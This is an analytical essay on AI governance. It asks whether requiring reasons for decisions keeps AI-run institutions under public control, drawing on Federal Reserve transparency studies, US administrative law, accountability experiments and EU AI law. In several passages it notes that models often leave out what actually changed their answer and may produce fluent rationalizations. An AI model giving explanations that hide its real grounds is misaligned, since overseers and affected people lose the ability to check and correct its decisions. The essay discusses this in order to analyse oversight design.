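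To isolate the effect of publicity, Hansen and his co-authors compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more reputation to gain or lose, whereas a recession or an editor affects everyone. The researchers reported the results as the difference between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, relative to the average before the change.

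In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about half relative to veterans', and they raised a wider range of topics, which fits the discipline effect. In the discussion of what to do, newcomers made about a third fewer statements, asked about half as many questions, and kept to a narrower range of topics. Their language also became more like that of members who agreed with Greenspan. These changes fit conformity. When the researchers repeated the test with an invented change in 1990, they found almost no effect, so newcomers and veterans had probably not already been diverging.

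The evidence on dissent is the weakest part. The researchers inferred the probability of agreeing with Greenspan from the topics members discussed, and it rose by only 3.5 per cent for newcomers relative to veterans. When they used the direct record of voiced disagreement instead, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

Hansen and colleagues then asked which effect was larger. They measured a member's influence by checking whether others later discussed the topics that member had raised, using a method similar to how a search engine ranks pages by their links. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. This is good evidence that newcomers contributed more information, but the study didn't measure whether the committee set better interest rates.

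The real discussion may also have moved elsewhere. Before each meeting, Greenspan used to visit the governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington, to explain which way he was leaning. The results became stronger when the researchers looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, so these private talks don't explain them. Greenspan and the governors may still have settled some decisions before anyone spoke on the record.

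Even a complete public record of votes can understate disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8 per cent of the time between 1989 and 1997, but officially voted against him only 7.5 per cent of the time. (The article originally gave the first figure as 28 per cent, which she later corrected.) Members without a vote that year disagreed 19.3 per cent of the time. Voters may have thought small differences weren't worth a formal dissent, or wanted to support Greenspan because he had to defend the decision in Congress.

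The change the Fed chair wants also passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). The committee's published reasons therefore largely describe what one person concluded and the others accepted. Lacker (2024), a former president of one of the regional banks, argues that viewpoints at the Fed had become less diverse, citing how few members dissented and how similar their speeches were during the recent inflation.

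This history suggests that if an agency using AI publishes the name of every official who overrules the software, junior staff may prepare their cases better but overrule it less often. Newcomers at the Fed asked fewer questions even with a five-year delay in publication. An agency could instead publish how often its staff as a whole overrule the software, and let an auditor see the individual cases.

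### How much the public can follow

Few people read transcripts of interest-rate meetings, and central banks' ordinary publications are hard to read too. Readability formulas, which measure the length of words and sentences, have tended to put these publications at about university level, beyond what many adults read comfortably. The formulas are crude, since "The bank sold gilts" scores as very easy even though most people don't know that a gilt is a British government bond.

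The Bank of England began publishing a simpler, illustrated summary of its main report in 2017. David Bholat and colleagues tested this kind of summary in "Enhancing central bank communications using simple and relatable information" (2019) by showing members of the public different versions and asking them about the content. People understood the illustrated summary better than the traditional one. A version that related the message to their own lives, for example to the prices they pay, improved their understanding further and slightly increased their trust in the Bank. Better understanding and greater trust are different achievements, since a bank making a mistake might also gain trust by writing more clearly.

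An American experiment raises the question of how much explanation the public needs. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber gave nearly 20,000 people different information about inflation and asked what inflation they expected. "Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations" (2022) reports that reading the Fed's full statement changed expectations by about as much, on average, as being told the inflation target. Reading a news article about the Fed's decision had about half the effect.

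For this purpose, a page of reasons added little to a single number. People could compare the number with the prices they paid in shops and leave the rest of the statement to professional analysts. This gives ordinary citizens some control only if those analysts are independent of the bank and willing to say so when it is wrong.

### Agencies and the hard look

Central banks give reasons mainly to politicians and the public. American regulatory agencies must also satisfy judges, who use "hard look" review to check that an agency examined the problem carefully before it made a rule.

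The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, which Mashaw uses as his main example. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to protect people in the front seats with either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The Reagan administration's road-safety agency cancelled the order in 1981. It noted that carmakers planned to fit nearly all their cars with detachable automatic belts, and argued that many people would leave them detached, so the rule might save few lives at a high cost.

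State Farm, an insurance company, sued. All nine justices agreed that the agency had made an obvious omission: if the belts were no good, it should have explained why it didn't require airbags. Under the Chenery rule, the Court ignored reasons that the agency's lawyers had thought of later. Five justices also rejected the agency's argument about belts. They reasoned that an automatic belt works until someone detaches it, so it ought to be used more by people who don't bother to fasten an ordinary one.

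The Court said a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it. Judges can apply much of this test without being engineers, as they did here when they noticed that the agency hadn't discussed airbags, which didn't require knowing how many lives airbags would save.

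In a partial dissent for four justices, William Rehnquist wrote that the agency's change of view seemed to be related to the election of a new president, which was probably the real reason. He considered this a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. The majority judged the technical explanation the agency had given. Hard look review may therefore encourage agencies to present political choices as technical ones. That would make their reasons less useful to voters, who can judge "we want less regulation" more easily than an estimate of how many people detach their seat belts.

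The insurers won the case, but the Court only made the agency reconsider and did not order airbags. In 1984 the government issued a new rule that would lapse if enough states made people wear seat belts. Too few did, and carmakers began to fit automatic belts and airbags. Congress settled the matter with a 1991 law that made airbags compulsory.

### Whether reasons encourage delegation

In *The Reasoning State* (2022), the American law professor Edward Stiglitz argues that legislators delegate to agencies partly because voters distrust legislators. He rejects the usual view that they delegate mainly because agencies know more. Legislators can claim that a law serves the public, but nothing obliges them to show this, and voters suspect them of serving donors. An agency has to publish its reasons and evidence, and a court can overturn its decision if they don't hold up. This gives people grounds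 to believe an agency that they don't have with a politician, and it makes both legislators and citizens more willing to let the agency decide.

The history only partly fits this. Congress gave agencies enormous powers in the 1930s, well before courts began to examine their reasoning closely in the late 1960s and 1970s. But those powers caused a long political fight, which ended with a 1946 law that required agencies to follow set procedures and let courts review their actions. Enforceable duties to give reasons may better explain why people tolerated delegation afterwards than why it began.

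If Stiglitz is right, a duty to give reasons that lets people challenge AI decisions would also make them more comfortable handing over more decisions to AI. This could be desirable where the reasons are true and the courts are competent to test them. But if the reasons are fluent rationalizations, people would delegate more because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

### Whether reasons slow agencies down

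The usual complaint about hard look review is that it causes delay. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rulemaking had "ossified". He blamed the courts, along with the White House and Congress, which had added more requirements. Since an agency can't know which objection a judge will find important, it has to answer all of them at length. It then starts fewer rules, hesitates to revise old ones, and issues informal guidance instead. Mashaw and David Harfst had already described a similar pattern at the road-safety agency in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). After defeats in court, the agency largely gave up on new safety standards and concentrated on recalling defective cars.

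Researchers who later counted rules found less of a problem. William Jordan examined rules that the main appeals court for agency cases had sent back between 1985 and 1995, and reported in 2000 that the agencies usually achieved what they wanted eventually. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied decades of federal rulemaking and found little sign that it was seriously or generally ossified, as agencies continued to issue many rules, most of them reasonably fast.

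Both sides may be right about different rules. A count gives a minor amendment the same weight as the airbag rule, and it can't include rules an agency never attempted because it expected to lose. Important rules are still at risk. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state borders. It held that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to explain whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out.

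This record is fairly encouraging about the burden of legibility (premise 6) for routine decisions, but unclear about it for major ones. It also comes from agencies that already take months or years to make rules. A requirement that adds three months to a two-year process would be unworkable for a system that has to decide within hours.

### What carries over to AI

Central banks have an unusually clear measure of success. The inflation target is one number, and a separate statistical office measures the result, so the Bank can't assess its own performance. Parts of an AI-run institution could have similar targets. For example, a benefits office could be required to keep wrongful refusals below 3 per cent, as measured by outside auditors. But there is no such measure of how much a city's outer districts deserve their buses. If the council invented one, the budget system would keep optimising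 for it, however poorly it matched what residents wanted.

Central banks also face thousands of outside economists who have much the same data and training as their own staff. Some make their living by predicting the banks' mistakes. A city could do this on a small scale by giving universities and charities copies of its budget system to test and paying some of them to find fault. It would have to keep paying for years, since its own transport officials have retired. Even then, outside criticism doesn't guarantee that insiders will disagree with one another, as Lacker's complaint about the Fed indicates.

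The power to dismiss officials is an inexact precedent, because legislators deliberately made central bankers hard to dismiss. A governor who misses the inflation target has to explain why in a letter but doesn't have to resign. Politicians can still decline to reappoint her, change the bank's mandate or take back its powers. These options depend on having other competent economists who could do the job. The imaginary city would get the same protection from a second supplier and a few trained officials if it arranged for them before it needed them.

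The threat of dismissal also has less effect on an AI model or its supplier than on an official. Publicity changed the behaviour of newcomers at the Fed because they cared what people would think of them in five years' time. An AI model has no career to protect, and a supplier with hundreds of customers can lose one city's business with little harm.

Interest-rate committees usually meet about eight times a year. Analysts have weeks to study each decision, and a mistake seldom has its full effect before the next meeting. Online platforms file too many statements under the Digital Services Act for anyone to discuss each one this closely, but an institution could still give this scrutiny to the rules behind its decisions. For example, a city could let its software process benefit claims at full speed but allow changes to the evidence rule only four times a year, after a month of public debate.

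The hardest condition to reproduce is that central bankers and their critics think in the same terms. A reader may doubt that a war explains the price of restaurant meals, but she knows what both are. Dowding and Taylor describe a system that recommends films to someone who likes action films, but may actually have learned to look for posters with flames and damaged buildings. It does well until the choice of films widens, and then it recommends something the viewer would never have picked. Similarly, a budget system may predict bus passenger numbers well from a pattern unrelated to why people travel, and fail once the city changes its routes.

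They add that people can question a human agent and at least try to follow the reasoning, as MPs do when the governor gives a vague answer. Many current AI systems can also answer follow-up questions in ordinary language, but the experiments with planted hints showed how easily such answers omit what produced the output. AI systems may also use the same words as people without sharing the concepts behind them. Cities can avoid part of the problem by using simpler models built from quantities that people recognise, such as fares and journey times. Dowding and Taylor note that complex models aren't always more accurate. Where they are, lawmakers cannot yet create this condition by passing a law.

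### Reasons or the other conditions

Central banks controlled inflation before they explained themselves much. Average American inflation fell from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 1983, but the Federal Reserve only began announcing its interest-rate decisions on the day it made them in 1994. It had a broad mandate from Congress, a determined chair and a result that anyone could see in shop prices. Central banks can therefore get good results without explaining themselves in the modern style, and the British experience of 2022 shows that such explanations don't guarantee good results.

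However, an institution can produce good results without being under public control. The Fed of the early 1980s brought inflation down but caused a deep recession, and people who thought the recession too severe had little information with which to propose a gentler course. They could either ask Congress to curb the Fed or put up with its policy. Once central banks published forecasts and votes, critics could make narrower proposals, such as Bernanke's advice to use more scenarios. The narrowed premise 1 left reasons this role of helping people change one part of an institution.

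Reasons worked in these cases because someone could use them. State Farm could afford to fight a federal agency and expected airbags to reduce its claims. The judges could cancel the rule, and the agency still had engineers who could write another. Without the insurer, the court or the engineers, the agency's weak explanation would have stood. Most residents of the outer districts have no organization like State Farm on their side, and a lawsuit over four evening buses would cost more than the buses.

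The precedents therefore support a duty to give reasons less strongly than its supporters might hope. They show it working when added to a settled goal, independent critics and a legislature that can take back the powers it delegated, but they include no clear case of it making up for the lack of these. A city that has to choose should pay for the outside critics and the spare officials first, because they could learn something even from a badly written explanation, and nobody else would read even the best one.

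## Whether requiring reasons locks in worse decisions

Outside critics and spare officials cost money but leave an institution free to make the best decision, while a duty to give reasons may keep it from doing so. If the council accepts only plans it can understand, it may reject a better plan because nobody can explain it. Premise 6 is that the delay and any loss in performance from requiring reasons are bearable. American rulemaking suggests that the delay usually is, at least for routine decisions. The loss in performance is harder to judge because nobody sees the decisions an institution would have made without the duty.

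### Experts who answer to non-experts

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can make people less honest. People who know the public will read everything they write may massage the truth, as a head teacher does when she writes a reference so bland that it reveals nothing about the pupil. Nguyen develops this into a dilemma in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Many of an expert's real reasons mean little to people without her training. If she has to justify herself to them, she can invent reasons they will accept or limit herself to actions whose reasons they can understand. Nguyen thinks the second option, which O'Neill did not consider, is worse because it wastes the expertise people came to the expert for.

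Experts can't put some of their reasons into words. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance, from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact together, that it needs urgent attention, without being able to say what alarmed her. Nguyen follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that beginners apply explicit rules and gradually leave them behind as they become experts. A doctor who may act only on reasons she can write down has to go back to applying explicit rules, as a beginner does.

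Nguyen distinguishes three effects: Deception, Limitation and Guidance. His example is the National Endowment for the Arts, the American agency that funds artists. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported had sold few tickets. Under Deception, the agency would choose plays as before and invent reasons afterwards, but this wouldn't have worked because ticket sales are public. Under Limitation, it would rule out plays that were likely to sell badly and choose the best of the rest. Under Guidance, it would choose the plays that would sell the most tickets.

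Methods adopted to justify decisions do sometimes come to guide them. The US Army Corps of Engineers planned its projects for over a century without cost-benefit analysis. It adopted the method to defend itself in Congress against charges of favouring particular states, and its engineers came to use it as their main guide. In another of Nguyen's cases, the State Department rates countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by how many traffickers they convict. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, which would lower its rating.

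These cases are better evidence against simple targets than against written reasons. An arts agency that only had to explain itself could write that a play was daring, even if few members of Congress could judge whether it was. Nguyen deliberately chose cases with numerical measures, as the most intrusive kind of transparency. The cases also don't show that decisions became worse overall. Cost-benefit analysis may have made the Corps overlook values that have no price, but it may also have stopped some dams that only a senator wanted.

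Nguyen accepts that judgment nobody can put into words may be skill, favouritism or prejudice, and that outsiders can't tell which. He therefore regards transparency as a useful check on corruption and bias, but one that also does harm. In a shorter version of the argument, he concludes that transparency is worth the harm when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. It does the most harm when skilled and well-meaning people have to satisfy overseers who are careless or ignorant of the work.

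### When the expert is a machine

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that detects infections in newborn babies more reliably than the doctors do, using tiny variations in heartbeat. When it raises an alarm, the doctors want to know why. The system could report that the baby's temperature is slightly high, which is true but had almost no influence on the alarm. Or the hospital could allow an alarm only when the system can cite a sign that doctors recognise, but then no alarm would sound for infected babies whose only sign was their heartbeat.

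Either result can happen without anyone intending it. The experiments with planted hints showed that models often leave out what changed their answer, even though nobody asked them to hide it. Training can also produce the equivalent of Guidance. If the developer rewards the system for alarms that doctors accept, the system will learn to raise alarms only when an acceptable reason is available.

The hospital has an advantage over anyone who supervises a human expert, because it can run the restricted and unrestricted versions on the same 10,000 old records and count how many sick babies each one misses. This directly measures how much accuracy the hospital loses by requiring legibility, but only because later blood tests show which babies were infected. Nguyen calls an outcome like this a litmus test, meaning a success that non-experts can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. He warns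 that non-experts often choose bad litmus tests. Donors used to rank charities by how little they spent on administration, which pushed some charities to hire too few people to work well.

Where no litmus test exists, people have little basis for believing that an AI system's judgment is better than theirs, and in some of these cases they have no reason to defer to it. American courts have used the COMPAS program to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Using information about defendants' social and economic position improves these predictions but tends to lengthen poor people's sentences. Nguyen points out that the program's developers know a lot about machine learning but have no special expertise in fairness. He thinks transparency is particularly justified when experts lack some of the knowledge their task requires.

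A duty to give reasons may also burden people more than machines. Nguyen describes a university support programme for LGBTQ+ students that wanted a space open only to them. Staff who had lived with harassment had a strong sense of why this mattered, but most of the administrators who had to approve the plan had not, and they saw it as discriminatory. Software can write three pages for or against such a plan in seconds. If every choice needs written grounds, a social worker with 20 years' experience and a bad feeling about a family will lose to a system that can always produce them. Her office may then hand more of her decisions to the system, in which case the duty will have contributed to the disempowerment it was meant to prevent. The office could avoid this by letting her unexplained suspicion trigger a closer look at the family without letting it decide the case.

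### Experiments on having to justify a choice

Experiments can show how people would have decided if they hadn't needed to explain themselves, which Nguyen's historical cases can't. The most famous is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The others wrote about how they had chosen their university subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. For those who had analysed their reasons, the correlation was only 0.11.

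Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students to choose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons, or assessed every feature of every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to name, such as how chunky a jam is, and give them too much weight.

It is odd to say that a student is wrong about which jam she likes, and a later study led by Wilson partly avoided this problem. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) describes how students judged five posters, two paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three more light-hearted ones. Students who had to give reasons more often took home a light-hearted poster, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice.

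The jam study is famous, but its evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five students explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, although five is too few to prove anything. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written. The evidence is weaker still for a bolder theory, that people make complex choices better while distracted. In an early experiment, 60 per cent of distracted people picked the best of four cars, against 25 per cent of those who deliberated, but a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction.

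The studies therefore support roughly what Wilson and Schooler claimed, that giving reasons can sometimes spoil a choice that depends on taste or perception. This problem should matter less for a housing claim, because the law already states the criteria in words. An official who has to write that the claimant earns too little is citing a factor she should have considered anyway.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that having to answer to someone else improves people's judgment only under narrow conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience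 thinks tend to shift towards its view, and those who learn only after deciding that they must justify themselves mostly look for arguments to defend their decision.

An ordinary duty to give reasons can easily violate these conditions. An official may decide a claim first, then write a letter explaining her decision for an appeal body whose preferences she already knows. She has much more incentive to defend the decision than to reconsider it. Her agency could instead tell staff, before they open a file, that a reviewer may question them about it, and keep the choice of files and reviewers secret. This would probably improve more decisions than requiring a longer letter.

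Professionals, too, can be swayed by a known audience. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting among advertising agency staff and found that accountability sometimes led participants to stress whatever the people they answered to would accept, even when other information was more accurate.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that, in most experiments, people decide better when held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) than for how it turned out (outcome accountability). People who must explain how they decided search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and are less likely to keep putting money into failing projects. But the advantage depends on the task. In one set of experiments, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks and better at tasks that required weighing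 many cues together, as Nguyen's paediatrician does.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real offices. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures the evaluator considered good, so they had to think of a method that anyone could accept. Employees usually do know, because their employer has a manual, and they can protect themselves by following it even when it is wrong. Interviews may also explain part of the benefit. Participants who had to explain their process often got one, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those judged on outcomes only received a bonus for being right.

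Patil and Tetlock later helped run a more realistic test, a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. However, those held accountable for their methods were better at passing on useful knowledge. This suggests judging decisions by their results where reliable results arrive soon enough, and asking for reasons mainly where such results don't or where other people need to learn from the reasons.

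None of these experiments tested software. They bear on the officials who choose an AI system, set its targets and sign what it writes.

### Two kinds of lock-in

The hospital can get stuck with bad decisions in two ways. The first, lock-in by explanation, happens if it forbids alarms that nobody can explain and so keeps missing babies whom the unrestricted system would have caught. The second, lock-in by opacity, can happen if it allows unexplained alarms. Suppose that a few years later it buys new heart monitors that record the signal slightly differently, and the system stops detecting one type of infection. Because the system always missed a few babies, nobody notices the extra ones, and the hospital keeps relying on it.

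A hospital can escape lock-in by explanation by lifting its ban, provided someone has kept the better system working. Lock-in by opacity is harder to escape because someone must first suspect a fault and then find it. By then, the doctors may have lost the habit of examining babies for early signs of infection, so they can't simply switch the system off. Gradual disempowerment involves this kind of dependence, so lock-in by opacity is the more dangerous of the two, other things being equal.

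Lock-in by explanation can be hard to see too. If the hospital never runs the unrestricted system, it can't count the babies that system would have saved. Nguyen also describes how people redefine an activity so that everyone can judge success at it. Because health is hard to assess and anyone can read a bathroom scale, people come to treat getting healthy as losing weight. An institution that had narrowed its aims like this would no longer notice what it was missing. The hospital can partly protect itself by running the unrestricted system in the background and recording the alarms it would have raised, without anyone acting on them.

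### When the less accurate system wins

A simple calculation shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose an agency can choose between an opaque system that wrongly decides 6 per cent of cases and a system with readable reasons that wrongly decides 10 per cent. Each develops faults like the one the new heart monitors caused, at an average rate of *r* a year. Each fault adds 10 percentage points of error until someone fixes it. That takes five years in the opaque system but only one in the other, because people notice the fault in the reasons.

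New faults arise at a rate of *r* a year. Each lasts five years in the opaque system, so in the long run that system has an average of 5*r* active faults and an expected error of 6 + 50*r* per cent. The reasoned system has an average of *r* active faults and an expected error of 10 + 10*r* per cent. The two error rates are equal when *r* = 0.1, or one fault every ten years. If faults arise more often than that, the reasoned system makes fewer mistakes. With one fault every five years, for example, the opaque system errs in 16 per cent of cases and the reasoned system in 12 per cent. With one every 20 years, the opaque system errs in 8.5 per cent of cases and the reasoned system in 10.5 per cent.

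In general, the break-even rate is the accuracy gap divided by the product of the error each fault adds and the extra years it lasts in the opaque system. Changing a single assumption changes the result substantially.

| Assumption changed | Faults a year above which the reasoned system wins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| The opaque system errs in 1 per cent of cases, not 6 | 0.225 |
| Each fault adds 2 points of error, not 10 | 0.5 |
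| Auditors find faults in the opaque system after two years, not five | 0.4 |
| The reasons reveal half the faults within a year, and the rest last five years | 0.2 |
| The reasons reveal no faults | It never wins |

If the reasons are boilerplate or rationalizations, the agency accepts four extra points of error and gets nothing in return. If fluent letters also reassured the staff so much that faults lasted six years instead of five, the reasoned system would be worse at any fault rate. Premise 6 therefore depends heavily on premises 3 and 4, because the extra error is acceptable only if the reasons are true and checkable.

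The calculation also assumes that the agency fixes a fault as soon as somebody sees it. The Robodebt tribunal explained in 2017 what was wrong with income averaging, but the scheme continued until 2020. If the agency in the example took four years to act on what the reasons revealed, faults would last five years in both systems, and the opaque system would always do better.

Other omitted factors favour the reasoned system. A claimant who receives a clear reason may get a wrong decision corrected. If four in ten wrongly decided claimants did so, and nobody could under the opaque system, the reasoned system's error rate would fall from 10 per cent to 6, matching the opaque system's even without any faults. The reasoned system's staff might also use the reasons to improve it, though the opaque system's developers might improve theirs faster by other means.

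If faults arise at random at the break-even rate, the two systems perform equally well on average, but the opaque system has no active fault about 61 per cent of the time, and it then beats the reasoned system by at least four points. The rest of the time it errs in at least 16 per cent of cases. An official who compared the two systems in a typical year would probably conclude that the duty to give reasons was a mistake.

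Nobody knows *r* for real government systems, and the records don't include faults that go unnoticed for five years. A government can use the example to identify what it needs to find out, but not to choose which system to buy.

### Designs in between

One alternative is to require reasons for a system's objectives and evidence of its track record, but not an explanation of every output. Nguyen notes that judging experts by results leaves them freer than examining their reasoning, because they can use whatever method works. Regulators already judge drugs this way, approving those that pass clinical trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. The hospital could explain how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more infection, and publish how many infections the system caught and missed.

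Auditors can monitor a system's track record even if they are less accurate than the system. Suppose they err in 12 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system errs in 6 per cent of cases, they will disagree with it about 17 per cent of the time. If a fault raises the system's error rate to 16 per cent, disagreement will rise to about 24 per cent. The auditors can infer from the rise that something has changed, but they cannot tell what it was.

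A track record can still be slow to reveal a fault or hard to interpret. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial reported in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients who took it than among those on another painkiller, but the manufacturer suggested that the other drug protected the heart. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after a further trial confirmed the danger. In 1999, the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues had already suggested that such drugs might promote blood clots, based on how they act on the body. Their account of the mechanism gave people a reason to take the first bad results seriously. An agency should therefore let outside researchers study how its system works, even if it is excused from explaining each output.

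The measures of success also need checking, or the agency will repeat the mistake of rating countries by their convictions. Nguyen contrasts a public that fixes the exact measure with one that sets a broad goal, such as a good education, and lets experts fill in the details. The broad goal leaves more room for expertise, but people have to trust how the experts interpret it. A track record also doesn't help someone whose file contains another person's debts, because she still needs to know which facts about her the system used.

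A second option is to let the agency use an opaque system for a trial period of, say, two years, after which its permission lapses unless somebody makes a case for renewal. However, a short trial is weaker evidence than it seems. If both systems in the example start without faults, any fault that arises in either system in the first year will still be active at the end of that year. The opaque system will finish the year four points ahead no matter how high *r* is, because its weakness appears only later.

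Expiry dates are more useful if each renewal requires a thorough audit. If an audit every two years found every fault, a fault would last one year on average, and the opaque system's expected error would fall to 6 + 10*r* per cent. It would then beat the reasoned system at any fault rate. So where auditors can recognise a wrong decision, regular audits may protect people better than requiring reasons does, without the loss of accuracy.

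Renewal can also become a formality. Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date of 2005. It then made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended the others, until the last of them lapsed in 2020. An agency that has dismissed the people who used to do the work will find it even harder to let a permission lapse, so an expiry date is credible only if the agency keeps another way of doing the job.

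A third possibility is to keep the duty as the default and make agencies justify any exemption. An agency that wanted to use an unexplained system would have to state publicly how much accuracy it would gain, how it had measured the gain, how soon someone would notice a fault, and who could take over if the system failed. These are roughly the quantities in the break-even calculation. The reasons for exemptions would also be easier to check than the reasons for individual decisions, because a city with 40 AI systems would have at most 40 applications to read instead of hundreds of thousands of letters.

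Somebody has to judge the applications, and Nguyen warns that relying on expert regulators recreates the same problem. If they use their expertise, the public can't follow their reasoning either, and they may favour an industry they hope to work in later. He finds some hope in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's suggestion that people can trace a chain of trust to experts they can't assess. Most people can't judge a theoretical physicist, but they can see that bridges stay up, and the engineers who build them rely on other specialists, who rely in turn on physicists. An exemption board could give the public a similar starting point by publishing how many of the systems it approved later proved faulty.

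Exemptions might still spread until the duty covered little of importance, especially if AI systems wrote persuasive applications. A legislature could cap the number of exemptions, so that each agency had to show that its case was stronger than the others. The hospital would have a strong case, because blood tests reveal its system's mistakes within days. The city could ask for an exemption for its forecast of evening bus passengers, which it could eventually check by counting passengers, but only if it ran the buses. It couldn't make the same case for its decision about how many passengers are too few, because no count could show that decision to be accurate.

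## What AI law requires and what it leaves out

No AI law would require the imaginary city to give reasons for refusing the buses, so it would not need an exemption from one. At the end of 2026, a European can demand an explanation when software refuses her a loan, and an American lender must give a rejected applicant its main reasons if she asks. These laws protect individuals when decisions are made about them, but they cover little of the delegation that could lead to gradual disempowerment. Since 2025, several governments have delayed or narrowed them, mostly to reduce the burden on business.

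### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) list three exceptions in *The explanation dialogues*: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person express their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

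Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask what an organisation does with their data. If the organisation makes decisions of this kind, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) describes how lawyers disagree about what this phrase requires. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a numbered introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but creates no rights itself. Another recital protects trade secrets.

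The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked the agency how it had assessed her. According to the Austrian court that heard her case, the information the agency eventually disclosed suggested that her credit was good, so it did little to explain the refusal.

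The Court of Justice ruled that an agency must explain to a person the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. It can't just send her a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because she couldn't follow either. It might instead tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

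In effect, this ruling requires the agency to give its operative reasons, the ones that actually determined the decision. It would rule out both the list of a model's weights and the letter that cites a low income when the refusal was based on a postcode. But the agency can still choose which counterfactual to give, and it doesn't have to defend the factors it uses.

It is uncertain whether existing tools can produce explanations that satisfy the Court. State and colleagues showed legal experts several machine-generated explanations of a credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the study couldn't establish that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The sample was small, and the experts answered before the Court ruled.

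Douglas thinks the problem goes deeper, because tools that explain a complex model after the fact only approximate how it works and become less reliable as the model becomes more complex. He would therefore limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough for people to trace. This limit may be stricter than necessary for the kind of explanation the Court suggested, because the agency can find a counterfactual by rerunning the model with different data, without approximating how it works.

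### The AI Act's three safeguards

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, from its deployer, the organisation that uses it.

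Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and they must remain aware of automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) welcomes one improvement on the GDPR, which is that Article 14 of the AI Act applies regardless of how much a human is involved in a decision. If a university uses software to recommend which students to admit and an employee makes the final choice, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, even if the employee approves every recommendation. But Laux finds that Article 14 demands effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it,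 and doesn't specify what qualifications an overseer needs. Although he was writing about drafts of the Act, the final Article 14 kept the same list of what overseers must be able to do and is no more specific about qualifications.

Laux expects overseers to fail sometimes, through incompetence or bad incentives, and wants institutions designed on that assumption. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision before the system's output takes effect from those who correct it afterwards, such as auditors. He proposes, among other principles, that overseers be required to justify themselves, serve for limited periods and decide collectively. Article 14 requires none of this. A benefits office could give a well-trained official the power to override its software without ever showing that she catches its mistakes. Reviewers often approve the output of such software without reading it.

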